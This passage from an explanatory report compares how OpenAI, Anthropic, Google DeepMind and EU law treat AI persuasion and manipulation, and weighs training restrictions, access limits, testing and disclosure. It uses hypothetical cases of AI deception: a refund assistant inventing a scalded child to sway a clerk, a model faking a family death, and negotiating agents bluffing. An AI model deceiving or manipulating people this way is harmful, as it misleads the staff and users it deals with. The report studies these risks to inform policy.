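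One of the new examples, described in Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, closely resembles the refund case. A user tells ChatGPT to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means, and customer service replies that it makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. Even with that instruction, ChatGPT may not invent a death in the family. It must admit that it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay. The rule therefore protects the airline's staff as well as the user.

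In another example, a user who has described himself as a committed Democrat asks ChatGPT about a Supreme Court decision. ChatGPT should give him both sides' arguments unless he has asked for a partisan view. A model that followed this rule would not choose information to fit a voter's existing leanings, which was Batista's worry.

OpenAI's models don't always follow its rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six companies against written rules for their behaviour. GPT-4.1 scored 79% on average against OpenAI's rules when judged by an OpenAI model, but scored lower on some important ones, including the rule against political manipulation. GPT-4.1 is now old, but OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec either, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

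The Spec mostly describes how finished models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec also contains some commitments about the company's aims in training and limits on deployment. But the promise about manipulation concerns how people use the models. OpenAI could keep that promise while rewarding a model for changing minds, as long as nobody then used the model to manipulate people.

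### Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies

Anthropic set out its current approach in a constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. The company wants Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and never by exploiting their psychological weaknesses or biases. El-Sayed and colleagues draw a similar distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation. Claude may still write a persuasive essay on request, because it's clear from the context that the essay doesn't state Claude's own views.

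Anthropic uses the constitution in training, so the document affects both what the company rewards and what it expects from the finished model. Training Claude to use invented evidence would clearly conflict with the constitution, but it might allow training Claude to be as convincing as possible with true evidence, even though Chang and colleagues found that honest examples can have unwanted effects.

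In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets capability thresholds for severe risks. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. It applies whether a model became manipulative through deliberate training or as a by-product, so this approach could detect an accidental increase that a rule about training would miss.

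These policies restrict manipulation or require tests for it, but none of the provisions described here forbids a developer from rewarding a model for changing minds by fair means.

### What European law prohibits

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited companies from selling, supplying or using some manipulative AI systems. The ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique aims to materially distort people's behaviour, or does so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate clause bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation in a similarly harmful way. Fines can reach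 €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The requirement of significant harm leaves out many unfair tactics. If the refund assistant falsely claims that a child was scalded, it deceives the clerk into a decision she would not have made, but losing the price of a kettle is unlikely to count as significant harm. The nurse in Daily Maverick's example would have a stronger case if a chatbot used her debts to talk her into shifts that damaged her health.

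The ban covers effects as well as aims, so a company can't necessarily escape it by showing that it never intended to distort anyone's decisions. This matters for an assistant that learns manipulation from sales data without being told to. Lawyers could still argue about whether a technique that no person chose is "purposefully" manipulative.

Article 5 covers systems that companies supply or use, and doesn't prohibit a training method in itself. A developer could run the Old Bailey game in its laboratory without breaking this rule, but the rule would become relevant if the developer released the resulting model as a sales assistant.

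The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, deals more directly with what models can do. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they meet their duties under the Act. Those with the most advanced models agree to assess four particular risks, including harmful manipulation. The Code describes this as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

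Signatories have to assess this risk and report to the EU's AI Office before they put a model on the European market. OpenAI has signed the Code, so it has agreed to assess a risk that it no longer tracks in its own framework. The report also has to describe how the developer trained the model, so regulators could learn from it whether the developer rewarded persuasion, though the Code doesn't forbid doing so.

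### Comparing the options

A developer or regulator can combine several measures, since each one addresses a different part of the problem.

| Measure | What it can prevent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Abstaining from persuasion training | Dishonest habits learned from rewards for changing minds | Persuasiveness gained from other training |
| Restricting access to persuasion-trained models | Use by fraudsters and campaigns | Leaks, and influence on the developer's own staff |
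| Testing models before release | Large increases that nobody intended | Small increases, and tactics the test doesn't count |
| Disclosing persuasion training | Secret rewards for sales or changed beliefs | False reports, and developers outside the rules |

The developer of a general assistant would lose little by leaving persuasion out of training. The gain from choosing persuasive replies was small for commercial models, and a model with ordinary instructions can already correct false beliefs and raise money. A company that sells negotiating agents could lose more, because Hua and colleagues' model improved a lot with practice at haggling. The company could still reward agreements that serve its customers while penalising bluffs.

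Restricted access suits models that a developer needs for research, such as debaters or simulated fraudsters for testing defences. It wouldn't work for an open model, because nobody can restrict access once people have downloaded it. The developer would also have to limit a restricted model's contact with staff, because the people who decide how to use it talk to it even if it never leaves the company.

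Testing is the only one of these measures that would catch an accidental increase like the one between the two versions of GPT-4o. A rough calculation shows how large the test would have to be. Suppose people's changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* points between two versions at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about

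15.7 × 20² ÷ *d*²

people for each version. That is about 510 people for the 3.50-point difference between the GPT-4o versions, and about 15,800 for the 0.63 points from picking replies. A company could afford the smaller test for every major release. It would rarely run the larger one, so it could easily miss a modest gain from deliberate training.

The developer would also need to test how often the model tries to persuade people without being told to, and whether it lies to the other side in a negotiation, because measuring the average change in people's opinions captures neither. If a model fails because it knows more and argues better, the developer can hardly remove the knowledge. The developer could make replies on political subjects both shorter and slower, which together eliminated the models' lead over coached debaters, but the answers would also be less informative.

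Disclosure can help where the test is too small to detect what the developer did. A developer could publish a list of every reward that depended on another party's reaction, including ratings, purchases, completed deals and changes in belief. Outsiders can't tell why the newer GPT-4o was more persuasive, and such a list would help them start investigating. An auditor would have to check the list against the training code, since a company could leave out an embarrassing reward. The shop could then find out whether the refund assistant's developer had rewarded it for every refund it obtained or only for those the shop owed.
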